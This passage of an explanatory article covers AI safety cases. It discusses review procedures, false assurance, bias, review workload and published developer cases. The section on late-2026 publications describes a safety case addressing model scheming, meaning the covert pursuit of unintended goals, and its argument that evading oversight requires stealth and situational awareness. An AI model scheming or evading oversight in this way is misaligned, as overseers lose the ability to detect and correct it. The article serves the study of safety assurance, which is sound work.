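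5. Search for interactions. Use a method such as STPA to find rules that defeat each other, and test safeguards together to find failures they share.
6. Record the gaps and their owners. Each gap needs a deadline and a person with the authority to fix it. The developer should start with doubts that are likely to prove correct, would do most damage to the argument and take little effort to investigate.
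7. Set triggers for review. RobotCorp's claim lasts three months, and any update to the model suspends the agent's right to add code until the team has checked the new version. A company that uses another firm's model also needs a way to detect updates, because the supplier may not announce them.

Most of this work is finite, since each source has a limited number of provisions and assumptions, but the developer can never finish searching for hazards and interactions. It should therefore decide in advance how many people will search and for how long, so that a release date doesn't determine when they stop.

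### False assurance, bias and the burden of review

Critics have long argued that safety cases can create false assurance, because adequate cases are hard to write and hard to review. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* warns of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise to approve a decision already made. A completeness claim could make this worse if readers treat it as a finding because it is worded confidently.

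Defenders of safety cases reply that a good one guides the design from the start and stays in use until the system is retired. Aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and test flights are only part of the argument for their safety. Publishing open defeaters would also help, because readers could see which doubts the developer hasn't resolved. But managers could still ignore those doubts, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

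AI adds a new version of this problem, since a model can write a fluent safety case that nobody in the company understands. In the RobotCorp trial, Barrett and colleagues designed tests in which the decision-maker has to explain the case, challenge it and predict what would happen if conditions changed. Nobody has taken the tests yet, so it is unclear whether they would expose a manager who had read only the summary.

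Confirmation bias is a related worry, because a team trying to show that its product is safe will tend to notice evidence that it is. Gleirscher and Carlan reply that hazard analysis has the opposite goal, since analysts succeed by finding dangers. Another answer is to appoint challengers to attack the safety case. An external review of a missile-defence system found a risk of accidental launch, partly because the reviewers had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

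Challengers can share blind spots too. Stephen Barrett led the two trials of Assurance 2.0 and the external review of Google DeepMind's case, so their broad agreement is weaker support for the method than it looks. A developer would learn more from a second team that used a different method.

Splitting a safety case into modules may also hide how the parts affect one another. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises proposals for separate cases for different stages of development, such as a model's initial training, because decisions at one stage affect risks at the next. The objection is sound if each team sees only its own module, but modules remain useful if someone is responsible for the links between them and for the claim that hazards don't combine.

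Review also takes a lot of work. Six people spent about a day a week for three months reviewing Google DeepMind's case, or roughly four person-months for one argument about one kind of risk. A developer could reduce this work by giving reviewers finished modules during development and asking them to recheck only what changes. Reviewers can also drop a line of argument once they find a fatal defeater, as the RobotCorp team did. Reusing modules helps less with completeness, because a new ability can create hazards even in parts of the system that haven't changed.

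### What developers have published by late 2026

As of late 2026, no developer appears to have published a safety case that explicitly argues that it lists every serious hazard of a whole system. Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro has one of the clearest published structures, but it addresses only severe harm from scheming, meaning the model's covert pursuit of goals its developers didn't intend. The case's external reviewers found missing side-claims, unresolved defeaters and no published hazard analysis. They also couldn't tell whether the company used the case when deciding to deploy the model.

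That case does rest on something close to a completeness claim, namely that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation. The reviewers looked for another route to severe harm and pointed to ordinary accidents. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

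Neither the CrowdStrike accident nor the Knight Capital accident involved stealth, so they cast doubt on the claim that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm. CrowdStrike is the stronger example because the reviewers defined severe financial harm as losses above $1 billion, and Knight Capital lost less than half that.

Anthropic has come closest to arguing explicitly that its list of hazards is complete. Its August Risk Report claims that its threat modelling is sufficient, which gives outsiders something specific to challenge. But the claim concerns only models with bad goals of their own, so it wouldn't show that the company had listed every hazard from misuse or ordinary mistakes. OpenAI was still calling for structured safety documentation in September.

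Companies that build products on these models have even less to work with. Barrett and colleagues say that frontier developers don't currently supply safety cases that treat their models as components and state the conditions of use a customer would have to meet. RobotCorp's team considered borrowing Google DeepMind's case but found that it assumed Google's own oversight, which customers don't get with the model.
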